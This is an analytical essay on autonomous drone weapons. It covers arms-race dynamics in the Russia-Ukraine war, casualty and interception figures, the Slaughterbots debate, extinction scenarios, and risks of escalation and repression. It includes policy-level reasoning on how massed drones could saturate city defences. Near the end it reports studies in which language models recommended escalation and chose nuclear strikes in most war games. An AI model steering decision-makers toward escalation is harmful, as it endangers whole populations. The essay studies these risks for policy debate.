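### Where the term fits

Russia and Ukraine are the closest fit to an arms race. Each side designs new drones and defences to beat the other's, and officials justify higher production by pointing to the enemy's. But because the two countries are at war, nobody knows how much of this competition would continue in peacetime. If both kept expanding production after a ceasefire, that would be strong evidence of an arms race in Huntington's sense.

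The race may also be drawing in countries that are at peace with Russia. Ukraine had signed 11 drone agreements with other countries by late September, most recently with Finland, and it expects them to bring more funding and production capacity. Its defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, has proposed joint factories in Europe, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів у 2027 році* (2026). If European governments buy drones for their own forces in response to Russia's, and Russia responds in turn, they would be in a peacetime arms race.

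The rivalry between the United States and China could become a drone arms race, but so far the evidence shows mainly one side reacting. The fighting in the Persian Gulf looks more like wartime adaptation. According to Rushton, Iranian drones got past American defences and caused billions of dollars' worth of damage, and Ukrainian specialists and interceptors then helped protect American bases.

The term "arms race" fits civil wars such as Sudan's less well, because the number of drones each side has depends heavily on its foreign backers. Many other governments are buying more drones, but this could reflect modernisation, a local insurgency or falling prices rather than an arms race. There is an intense regional arms race, but it is not clear that the global one predicted in the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons has begun.

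### Whether the competition favours autonomy

A race to build more drones does not have to involve making them autonomous. Twenty million drones a year is about 55,000 a day, which 5,500 pilots could use if each flew ten a day. Covering rest days, losses and the rest of each crew might take several times as many people, but an army of hundreds of thousands could supply them. Autonomy would save training and labour, but the number of drones alone does not make it necessary.

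Scharre thinks there could be an arms race in speed, in which armies hand decisions to machines because their enemies' machines react faster. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do if its competitors used machines that made bad decisions but were faster. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms had to automate because people could not keep up with their rivals' algorithms. He expects the change to take decades in most kinds of fighting and thinks armies will still have choices about how they use the technology.

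The problem already exists in a limited form over Kyiv. A drone flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 45 seconds. The fastest interceptors in wide use typically reach 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, so a crew can hit such a drone only by launching ahead of it and aiming for the right point on its path. The commander of one air-defence unit told the Associated Press that even the current jet-powered drones move too fast for his crew to "get a proper lock". Manufacturers are training AI to guide interceptors because Russia's drones have become faster, not because of jamming, so a rival's weapon is directly creating demand for autonomy.

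In this case, however, the target is another drone, and manufacturers still expect pilots to fly the new interceptors. Mistaking one drone for another does much less harm than mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. For attacks on people and vehicles, jamming is still the best-documented pressure towards autonomy, and there is no good public evidence that any army has let software choose human targets because its enemy did so first.

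## Whether drones could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction

The argument's fourth premise is that the harm from autonomous drones could be very large. People who call drones weapons of mass destruction may mean that one attack could kill thousands of people, that it could kill most of a city's population, or that drones could wipe out humanity. Each is hundreds or thousands of times worse than the one before, so even good evidence that an attack could kill thousands is only weak evidence that drones could do either of the others.

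### Casualties in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian losses that Ukraine counted, or about 70%. Choussat puts drones' share of casualties in the war at 80%. According to Thomas, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put their share of strikes at 95%, but a strike may hit only an empty vehicle and cause no casualties.

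According to the ministry, the army records each hit on video in its battlefield data system, Delta, and the hit is then verified by Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says the real toll is higher because his pilots count only losses verified in Delta (Mukhina, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, 2026). But units earn points for verified hits, which they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as the video allows. The video also may not show how badly a soldier was wounded. The total is therefore better evidence of the scale of the losses than of their exact number.

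Ukraine says it makes ten million drones a year, which would be about eight million over the period of those losses, or roughly 27 for each Russian casualty. The number of attack drones per casualty must be lower, because the ten million include interceptors, reconnaissance drones and bombers that fly many missions. It is probably still far more than one. Bad weather can also reduce the toll. When Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November, the drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

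The figures for civilians are much smaller. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October. Short-range drones killed 68 of them. Long-range weapons killed 177, but this category combines drones with missiles, so drones killed between 68 and 245 of the 372. Missiles are often much harder to stop than drones. Ukraine recently intercepted only 8% of Russia's ballistic missiles over about three months, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

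Older weapons can still be deadlier than drones in a single attack. Glide bombs killed 92 civilians in October. On 2 November several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to collect aid, and Ukrainian authorities said 72 people died, according to the mission's statement *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

In the first ten months of 2026, the mission counted 2,957 civilian deaths from all weapons. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that almost 18,000 civilians have died since February 2022. A single drone attack that killed 3,000 people would roughly match ten months of civilian deaths from all weapons in Europe's largest current war. Most of the drones in these figures had pilots or flew to points people had chosen, so the figures show how deadly drones are but not how much deadlier autonomy would make them.

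### Russell's argument and *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell argues that autonomous drones could kill on a mass scale because an attack would require few people. An attacker needs 10,000 pilots to fly 10,000 piloted drones at once. If the drones choose their own targets, a few people can launch all of them, and the size of the attack depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can afford. In an interview with Breaking Defense (2019), a military news site, Russell said that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He contrasted drones with a new American tank, which cost about $9 million, and said there were far cheaper ways to destroy a city or kill its inhabitants.

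The number of deaths in such an attack depends on three quantities:

deaths = N × (1 − s) × k

Here N is the number of drones launched, s is the share that the defenders stop, and k is the average number of people killed by each drone that gets through. With autonomy, the number of pilots no longer limits N. Whether an attack causes mass destruction also depends on s and k, and most of the dispute since 2017 has been about those two values or about whether anyone would want to launch a large number of drones.

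The film *Slaughterbots* dramatized Russell's argument. It opens with a fictional company head showing off a palm-sized drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill a person. Terrorists later use such drones against students at a university. Russell appears at the end to ask viewers to help stop the development of these weapons.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre answered the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In an excerpt published by CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked, he wrote that the technology was feasible but called the story "very much science fiction". He argued that the film relied on four other assumptions, which ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*, 2018). Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. The researcher Alexey Turchin summarises their main points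 in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors answered that nations may have an incentive to build large drone armies. Russia and Ukraine have since built very large ones, but for use against soldiers, vehicles, refineries and power stations, and most of their drones are much bigger than the film's. Three years after the film, a sceptical commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like those in the film, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or so useful. There is still no public evidence of a government programme to build drones for killing civilians en masse, though a secret one is possible.

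He also rejected the assumption that there is no effective defence. He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. Russell's side replied that defence is not easy. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones, called defence a hard research problem. He wanted governments to fund the work early so they could produce defences quickly when needed.

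The film also assumes that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. Scharre thought they could, although he conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He compared this to the use of cars to ram crowds. Russell and his co-authors thought terrorists could obtain large numbers of drones. Hundreds of armed groups have since used drones, which supports the view that such groups can get them, but they have mostly used small numbers of commercial models flown by pilots.

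Finally, Scharre doubted that terrorists could launch large, coordinated attacks. The reply was that they could, once they had the drones. Within weeks, someone attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. In his closing response, published by DSIAC, an American military information centre, Scharre predicted more such attacks, with more drones and more autonomy. He still thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction".

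His prediction has held up well so far. Resistance groups in Myanmar used 24 drones at Meiktila in 2024, and separatists in Mali sent about 25 against the camp at Gao in 2026. Both attacks were larger than the one in Syria, but they would have to be a hundred times larger to resemble the film's premise.

States can already launch hundreds or thousands of drones in a night. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia launched 707 long-range drones at Ukraine in its largest attack in November, and that the Russian defence ministry said it had destroyed 1,441 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16 November. But neither country was trying to kill as many people as possible. Ukraine mostly aimed at industry, and Russia mostly at energy, transport and other infrastructure, so these attacks give only a weak indication of what would happen if a state aimed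 that many drones at people.

Scharre thought the two sides largely agreed about the technology. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he attributed much of their disagreement to politics, sociology and different expectations about how institutions would react. This seems right about terrorists and government programmes, but less so about defence, which people can test.

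### Choussat's case that killing civilians is easier

Autonomy has progressed slowly on the battlefield, and even armies with huge budgets still rely on pilots. Choussat argues that this doesn't mean it will be long before someone is able to send thousands of autonomous drones against a city, because battlefield drones have a harder job.

A drone at the front has to tell friend from enemy, ignore decoys and hit armour where it is weak. A drone used to kill civilians indiscriminately needs almost none of these abilities, because it only has to recognise a person and reach them. Choussat quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that someone who doesn't care about civilians can "simply hit any target that moves". He concludes that ethics and military priorities hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

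The comparison with weapons of mass destruction is sound for targeting. The errors that make autonomous drones unreliable under the laws of war, such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier, would not matter to an attacker seeking mass casualties. But the attacker would also have to build or buy the drones in great numbers, get them to the city and make them work together well enough to be useful. A drone's ability to find one person in a test is poor evidence that ten thousand drones would do so in a real city.

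Choussat accepts that most countries have no reason to build indiscriminate drones, since an army gains from choosing its targets. He expects interest mainly from rogue states that lack nuclear weapons and want a way to threaten stronger countries. In his view, chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city, and biological weapons could come back to harm the country that used them. A drone attack could do great damage and stay within one city, which would make the threat more believable.

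A reader of *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, the forum copy of his article, objected that anyone who wants to kill random civilians has cheaper options than sending a $500 drone after each one, such as the ordinary bombs that air forces dropped on cities in the Second World War. October's figures from Ukraine give this objection some support, because glide bombs killed more civilians than short-range drones did. The objection is strongest for states that have an air force. A state or group without one can't drop glide bombs, and drones might be the best substitute it could get.

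### How many drones get through

Ukraine has the best data on stopping long-range drones, and its success rate depends heavily on the type of drone. In the week of 22–28 November it shot down 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones, or 77%, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). It stopped 91% of the others, which were propeller-driven drones and decoys. Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) reports that 255 jets and roughly 70 others got through. Jets made up less than 60% of the drones launched but nearly 80% of those that got through.

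On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that his forces were stopping at least 80% of jet-powered Shaheds and 95 to 100% of ordinary ones, according to Fenbert. The rate for jets had been about 55% in September, though it varies from day to day. On 30 September Ukraine stopped 84% of them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). All of these rates come from Ukraine, which wants to reassure its citizens but also to persuade allies that it needs more help.

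A drone defense is better judged by the share of drones it misses than by the share it stops. Raising the interception rate by 15 percentage points, from 80% to 95%, cuts the number of drones that get through by three quarters.

| Drones launched | Through at 55% stopped | At 80% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
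| 100,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The table uses the same interception rate however many drones arrive, but a defence has only so many crews, guns and interceptors. Suppose it can engage 500 drones at once and stops 95% of those it engages. It would let through 25 of 500 drones. If 5,000 arrived together, it would still stop only 475, or less than 10%, and 4,525 would get through. Russia launched an average of 273 drones a day against the whole of Ukraine in the last week of November, so the 83% that Ukraine stopped that week is an unreliable guide to what would happen if thousands reached one city within an hour.

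Supplies can run out too. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters bring down 40% of all jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine has trouble getting air-to-air missiles for them. If the F-16s ran out of missiles and nothing replaced them, the interception rate would drop from 80% to 40% and three times as many jet-powered drones would get through.

### What each defence can do against autonomous drones

These rates mostly concern large, long-range drones. In October Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 short-range drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). If Russia uses ten million drones a year, or more than 800,000 a month, that would be only about 5% of them. The count may well leave out drones that front-line units jammed or shot down. Even so, armies seem to rely much more on jamming small drones,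 hiding from them and putting up nets than on shooting them down.

Jamming is the defence that autonomy weakens most. Choussat calls it the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine, but it has no effect on decisions that a drone makes on board. It can still disrupt satellite navigation and messages between drones in a swarm. Over Kyiv, however, jamming may have caused drones to hit buildings other than their targets instead of stopping them. A drone meant to kill anyone it can find could still kill people if it were diverted in this way.

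Physical barriers work whether or not a drone has a pilot. Both armies hang nets over roads, and Scharre's chicken wire would protect a window. Such barriers are cheap when people know which places to protect and have time to do it. Choussat objects that nets protect only what is behind them and that people have to install them before an attack. Few households in a country at peace would install them.

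Guns are a proven defence against aircraft, but they have a short range. Bullets and falling wreckage also endanger people below, which matters more in a city than at the front.

Interceptor drones have made it much cheaper to defend against Shaheds. Choussat points out that the United States has spent millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds that cost tens of thousands. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs about $2,300. That is still more than four times the price of a $500 FPV drone, but a rich country could afford it to protect a city. Detecting thousands of small drones and having enough interceptors ready in the right places would be harder. Radar struggles to tell a small, low-flying drone from a bird or a tree.

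Lasers and high-power microwaves might destroy many drones at little cost per shot. Turchin notes that lasers need a clear line of sight. Microwaves can disable the electronics of several drones at once, but Choussat warns that buildings would shield drones already in the streets. The value of both weapons against a mass attack is still a forecast, since neither is on the Ukrainian ministry's list of what its forces use against air targets: aircraft, missile units, mobile gun crews, drone operators and electronic warfare.

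Either side could gain the advantage. According to *A war of drones*, Ukraine fell behind because its leaders had failed to anticipate Russia's switch to jets, but it had made up much of the difference by December. The side that is behind seems to need several months to catch up, which is tolerable in a long war but not in a surprise attack on a city.

### Why a city is harder to protect than a base

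An air base is small, and its commander knows what an attacker will want to hit. The commander can put aircraft under concrete, hang nets, clear nearby trees and allow gunners to fire at anything that flies. Soldiers have shelters and have practised using them. An attack that damages a few trucks but misses the aircraft has mostly failed.

An attacker who wants to kill civilians in a city can target anyone, and each drone that reaches a person is a partial success. Defenders have to protect homes, schools, markets and bus stops all at once. They can't clear the area or fire freely, and tall buildings block their sensors and lines of fire.

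Size alone makes a city much harder to defend than a base. Suppose each defensive position can protect everything within one kilometre. A base with a radius of two kilometres needs at least four positions, because its area is four times what one position can cover. A city with a radius of 15 kilometres, slightly smaller than Kyiv, needs at least 225. The attacker can also send every drone to one district, so the defenders would have to make every position strong enough to meet a concentrated attack or move interceptors across the city very quickly.

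Cities do offer some protection from drones. Most people are indoors most of the time, and walls and closed doors stop small drones better than an open trench does. Ukrainians also have sirens, shelters and years of practice. Together, these keep deaths per drone low, which is a large part of why so many attacks on Kyiv kill a few people or none. A city that had never experienced an air raid would lack most of this preparation.

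### Thousands of deaths or a whole city

Russia's long-range campaign gives a rough value for k, the number of deaths per drone that gets through. According to Owl Insight, Russia launched 6,421 drones at Ukraine in November and Ukraine brought down 5,284, leaving 1,137. In October, the latest month with UN figures, long-range drones and missiles together killed 177 civilians. If drones caused all of those deaths, and about as many got through as in November, k would be about 0.16, or one death for every six drones that got through.

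At that rate, an attack by 10,000 drones would kill about 300 people if the defenders stopped 80% of them. If every drone that got through killed one person, the attack would kill 2,000. The current rate reflects drones that mostly aim at infrastructure, including some decoys without warheads, used against a population accustomed to taking shelter. Drones designed to hunt people would probably kill more, though soldiers' experience suggests that one death per drone is too high an estimate. A well-organised state could therefore probably kill thousands of people in one attack, especially if it took an unprepared city by surprise. Such an attack would need more drones than any armed group is known to have used.

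Killing most of a city's population would be much harder. If 80% of drones were stopped and each of the rest killed one person, killing a million people would take five million drones. Ukraine takes six months to make that many drones of all kinds, and the attacker would have to use them all on one city.

Choussat reaches a larger toll because he expects many people to die in the first attack and more to die afterwards. If armed drones remained a threat in the streets, people couldn't go out for food or medical care and rescuers couldn't get in. He compares the result to the front line in Ukraine, where soldiers may be cut off in their positions. In the equation, k would rise far above one, because a single drone could endanger everyone who needed to use a street.

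Whether this would work depends on how long the drones lasted and how quickly soldiers could clear them, and nobody has tested either. The closest real case is Kherson, a front-line city where Russian pilots have hunted civilians with small drones for about two years. The UN mission recorded six civilian deaths and 105 injuries in the city and surrounding region in October, fewer than in earlier months, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire. Drones have made daily life in Kherson dangerous but have not killed most of the people who stayed. Choussat, however, imagines far more drones arriving at once, in a city with no time to adapt, so Kherson is only weak evidence against his scenario. Under his assumptions, drones could conceivably destroy a whole city, but this has never happened.

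### Turchin's conditions for a global catastrophe

Turchin asks whether drones could kill everyone. He starts with a simple model in which nobody has a defence. If each drone destroys itself and kills at most one person, an attacker would need about ten billion drones to kill about ten billion people. The cheapest small camera drones cost about $30 when he wrote, so the drones alone would have cost about $300 billion. He thinks a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost about $10.

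He then turns each of five common objections to the idea into a condition that would have to be true for drones to be a global risk.

| Turchin's condition | Whether it holds in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1 | No. Small attack drones cost hundreds of dollars |
| Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres | Only large drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars |
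| Drones can get past defences and outnumber protected targets | Partly. Many get through, but nobody has enough for a global attack |
| Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, cheap self-driving software | Unknown |
| An arms race, a great conflict, a cyberattack or a mistaken command leads to their use against whole populations | Partly. Russia and Ukraine are racing, but no government is known to be building drones for this purpose |

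The price condition is the furthest from being met. At $500 each, ten billion drones would cost $5 trillion, several times what the United States spends on defence in a year. Turchin expected mass production to lower the price, citing a rule of thumb that making a thousand times as many of something cuts its unit cost about sevenfold. That would bring a $10 drone down to about $1.30, but a $500 drone only to about $70. He based his starting price on toys, and a drone that can fly outdoors, recognise people and carry a weapon costs much more.

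Production is also too low. If Russia and Ukraine each make ten million drones a year, together they would need 500 years to make ten billion. Factories could grow quickly, especially if robots ran them, but the effort would be huge and visible, and a much smaller arsenal could serve the same military purposes.

A single drone design also has to meet both conditions. A Shahed can fly more than 1,000 kilometres but is thousands of times too expensive. An FPV drone is closer to the required price but can usually fly for only about 15 minutes. Even if one design met both conditions, Turchin doubts that drones would reach the most remote islands or the crews of submarines, so some people would probably survive.

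He puts the chance that drones alone could cause human extinction at around 1%, but he doesn't derive this number from the model, so it is best read as "unlikely but not impossible". Some of the conditions aren't currently met, so the risk is probably far smaller for now. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war in which countries also used nuclear and biological weapons. Drones wouldn't have to cost $10 or number in the billions to make such a war worse. They might kill survivors or prevent a recovery, but the other weapons would do most of the killing.

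## Whether autonomous weapons make war and repression easier

Autonomous weapons could do great harm without killing thousands of people in one attack. They might make governments more willing to start wars, let a small clash grow into a war that nobody chose, or free a ruler from depending on soldiers who could refuse orders. Making the weapons more accurate would not prevent most of this, and might make some of it worse.

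### Wars that cost the attacker fewer lives

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make the world less stable even if the weapons followed basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than ordinary armies do, and that more capable weapons would make the instability worse. They expect many of the weapons to fall short of these standards.

When a strong country is deciding whether to invade a weak one, its leaders have to consider the deaths of their own soldiers and the anger these would cause at home. If their army were mostly machines, fewer soldiers would die, so the leaders would face less opposition and might start wars they would otherwise have avoided. The weak country could no longer deter them by threatening to kill their troops. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that it would turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead.

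In such a war, sparing the attacker's soldiers may save few lives overall. Suppose an invasion would kill 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 9,000 other people. Replacing all the attacker's soldiers with machines would reduce deaths by a tenth, but if the number of invasions then rose by just over 11%, total deaths would be as high as before.

Two equally strong countries could both send machines to fight and lose them with little political damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect this to produce more "low intensity" conflicts, some of which could grow into wider wars. Even if these wars were rare, they could cause most of the harm. For example, if a typical clash between machines killed 100 people, but one in a hundred grew into a war that killed 100,000, those wars would cause about nine tenths of the deaths.

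In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory that war is a failure of bargaining. Two governments would usually do better to agree at once to the terms a war would eventually produce. They fight because they disagree about who would win and how much each side would endure, and fighting settles the disagreement. A government that risks only machines reveals little about how much it would sacrifice. Gartzke therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent but less decisive.

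The loser of a battle between robots can build more robots instead of giving in. To force a settlement, the winner would have to threaten something the loser values more, and Gartzke expects the targets to be factories and eventually civilians. A weak country fighting a robot army has the same incentive to target civilians. He recalls that a Somali warlord persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by inflicting 18 American casualties. An enemy with no American soldiers to attack would have to look for other Americans to target.

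But Gartzke also expects some weak countries to concede when they see they cannot win. Automation might then prevent wars in some places while causing them in others, so the total number of wars could rise less than we would expect from war becoming easier to fight.

### Whether drones make the public readier to fight

No country has fought a war with machines alone, so the evidence on whether autonomous weapons make war politically easier comes mainly from remotely piloted drones. In an online experiment described by The American Prospect, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh gave Americans different versions of a news story about a possible military operation. Participants were noticeably more willing to use force when drones would be used to avoid military casualties. The prospect of civilian casualties lowered their willingness more than anything else he tested. According to Lawfare,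 the 1,248 participants were a convenience sample, so their answers may not represent the views of Americans overall.

Later work by Walsh cast doubt on the effect. People who read that a president has chosen drones may guess that the mission is unusually dangerous for ground troops, and so judge a different mission as well as a different weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which the weather, rather than the president, determined whether drones or troops would attack. Support for the attack was the same for both.

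This is a serious problem for the claim that sparing soldiers makes the public more warlike, but it doesn't quite disprove it, because real leaders do choose their weapons and can tell voters that a drone strike puts no soldiers at risk. Public opinion can also affect what leaders do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, cites experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

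Leaders may find drones attractive whatever the public thinks. *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that American drone strikes rose from around 50 under President Bush to more than 500 under President Obama. It attributes the difference partly to Obama's dislike of risk, since Bush was more willing to send crewed aircraft. Some of Obama's drone strikes may therefore have replaced crewed ones, so the increase does not show how many extra attacks drones made possible.

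The constraint may be weakest in the countries that worry Western governments most. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. Russia has also continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, and a government that can withstand so many deaths has less to gain politically from avoiding them. But the dissertation's model of a confrontation over a third country suggests that autonomous weapons could encourage war in other ways, such as by improving an attacker's chances of winning or reducing the economic cost. These effects are uncertain, and each would be marginal.

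Most of this evidence also reveals little about what autonomy itself would add. The pilot of a large American drone already sits far from the fighting, so replacing that pilot with software would not save a soldier's life. Autonomy would do more to protect FPV pilots, who work near the front, and most of all infantry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument therefore depends largely on machines that can take and hold ground. There is no sign of a war without soldiers in Ukraine, where drones have mostly made the front deadlier for them.

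Autonomy could even make war politically harder for a government. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But this opposition may be fragile. People who thought AI was beneficial were more favourable to its military uses, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experiments in the United States found that support depends on the context. A government that wanted to use these weapons would probably present them in the context where people support them most.

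The claim that machines make force easier to use is more plausible for small operations than for invasions. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and air force reserve officer, concluded that drones have made leaders willing to use force in more situations. He does not find that the resulting confrontations usually escalate.

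### Escalation by accident

Suppose two countries' armed drones patrol the same border, and each side has programmed its drones to return fire. One drone mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attack and shoots. If the two sides take turns to fire every ten seconds, and their commanders need two minutes to understand what is happening, the drones have time for 12 turns. If each side answers one shot with one shot, they fire 12 shots in total. If each side answers with twice as many shots as the other just fired, they fire more than 4,000, unless they run out of ammunition first.

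*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) points out that faster combat could make human supervisors a liability, because they couldn't react quickly enough. But the problem in this example comes as much from the rule for returning fire as from speed, and an army can write that rule cautiously. The army could limit the number of shots or order its drones to retreat when they lose contact with their commanders, though an enemy might then exploit the restriction.

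The best evidence that drones can calm a crisis comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). Lin-Greenberg split 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional country shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone and three lost a plane and its crew of four.

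All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as public condemnation, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "If they shot our service members, we retaliate," one participant explained, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

Seven teams are too few for statistical analysis, but Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers also supported the result, and real cases fit it. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a person on board would have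 made "a big, big difference".

Lin-Greenberg, in *The Remote Revolution*, gives two further reasons why drones may be less destabilising than people feared. They can gather intelligence that helps governments avoid a larger conflict, and a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. He argues that drones therefore give governments more ways to confront each other without going to war. But he also warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders may start more confrontations because each one seems to carry little risk.

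These findings mostly concern how governments respond to the loss of a machine. A serious accident with an autonomous weapon would probably kill someone, and the victims' government would have the same reason to retaliate as the teams that lost a crew. It would also have to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The Forge, an Australian defence website, lists the difficulty of distinguishing errors among the ways autonomous systems could drive escalation. An apology might not help much, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame the software.

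People cause such accidents too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow and nearly provoked American strikes on the island. A machine would not have acted out of fear or frustration. But thousands of drones may carry the same faulty program, so one fault could affect many more weapons than an officer's bad judgement, which is limited to one battery.

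Mistakes would be most dangerous if they seemed to threaten nuclear weapons. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Israel's BlueWhale, an uncrewed vessel that can hunt submarines for two to four weeks at a time. If large numbers of such vessels made submarines easier to track, a government might fear losing its missiles and feel pressure to use them early. Drones can also threaten nuclear forces on land. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack on such forces need not lead to nuclear war. However, Russia knew who had attacked it and still had its missiles.

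Governments might respond to this kind of threat by automating parts of their nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is more believable when the leader cannot easily call off the launch, but that also makes an error harder to stop.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models tended to recommend escalation in simulated crises, in some cases including nuclear strikes. In a later experiment, three widely used models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of war games, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026). These results are weak evidence about drones, whose software steers and recognises targets but does not plan a war. They are more relevant to commanders who might ask a language model for advice. Common Dreams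 quotes Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time.

### Power without soldiers who can refuse

In the conference talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Suarez (2013) argued that the way people fight shapes the way they are governed. He said that castles and armour were so expensive in the Middle Ages that a few people could dominate everyone else. Gunpowder made large armies more important, and rulers who needed their people to fight began to share power with them. Autonomous weapons need few people, so he feared that they could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy" (Amara's transcript).

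He also described how a repressive government might use them against its opponents. Marketers study phone records, emails and payments to find the people at the centre of a social network. The government could use the same data to find the organisers of a protest movement and kill them before the movement grew. If many countries copied the same cheap drone, its wreckage might not show who had sent it, so critics who had fled abroad would be in danger too.

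The LessWrong post *Near-Term Risk*, which responded to the talk, added that drones, unlike soldiers, cannot revolt, so a would-be tyrant who had them would not need to persuade an army to attack its own people. The post treated this as a separate problem from general AI, because the danger comes from the people who command the weapons and does not require the weapons to be very intelligent.

Autonomous weapons would remove the chance that soldiers refuse orders, a safeguard that has sometimes mattered a great deal but already fails quite often. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the army crushed the protests without him.

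One commenter replied to the post that human soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered. A drone may kill people efficiently, but it will not torture them out of boredom or rape them. This is an advantage in a war where commanders want to obey the law. It is little help against a ruler who orders a massacre, since a machine would carry out the order without hesitating. Another commenter added that soldiers find it harder to regard their own countrymen as the enemy.

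The same reply proposed accountable drone warfare instead of a ban, because a machine can record its orders and the main steps of its decisions much more completely than soldiers can remember theirs. But records restrain a government only if a court or parliament can obtain them, and a ruler who has taken over the state can delete them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that accountability would decline, because fewer soldiers on the battlefield would mean fewer witnesses to war crimes.

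Another commenter objected that if governments outlawed killer robots, only rogue nations would have massive drone armies. That is a reason for a country to want the weapons for defence against other countries, but a much weaker reason to let its own police or presidential guard use them at home, because a domestic ban would not depend on foreign governments keeping their word. But a leader could turn an army's drones on the public, so keeping them for defence would still leave some risk of repression.

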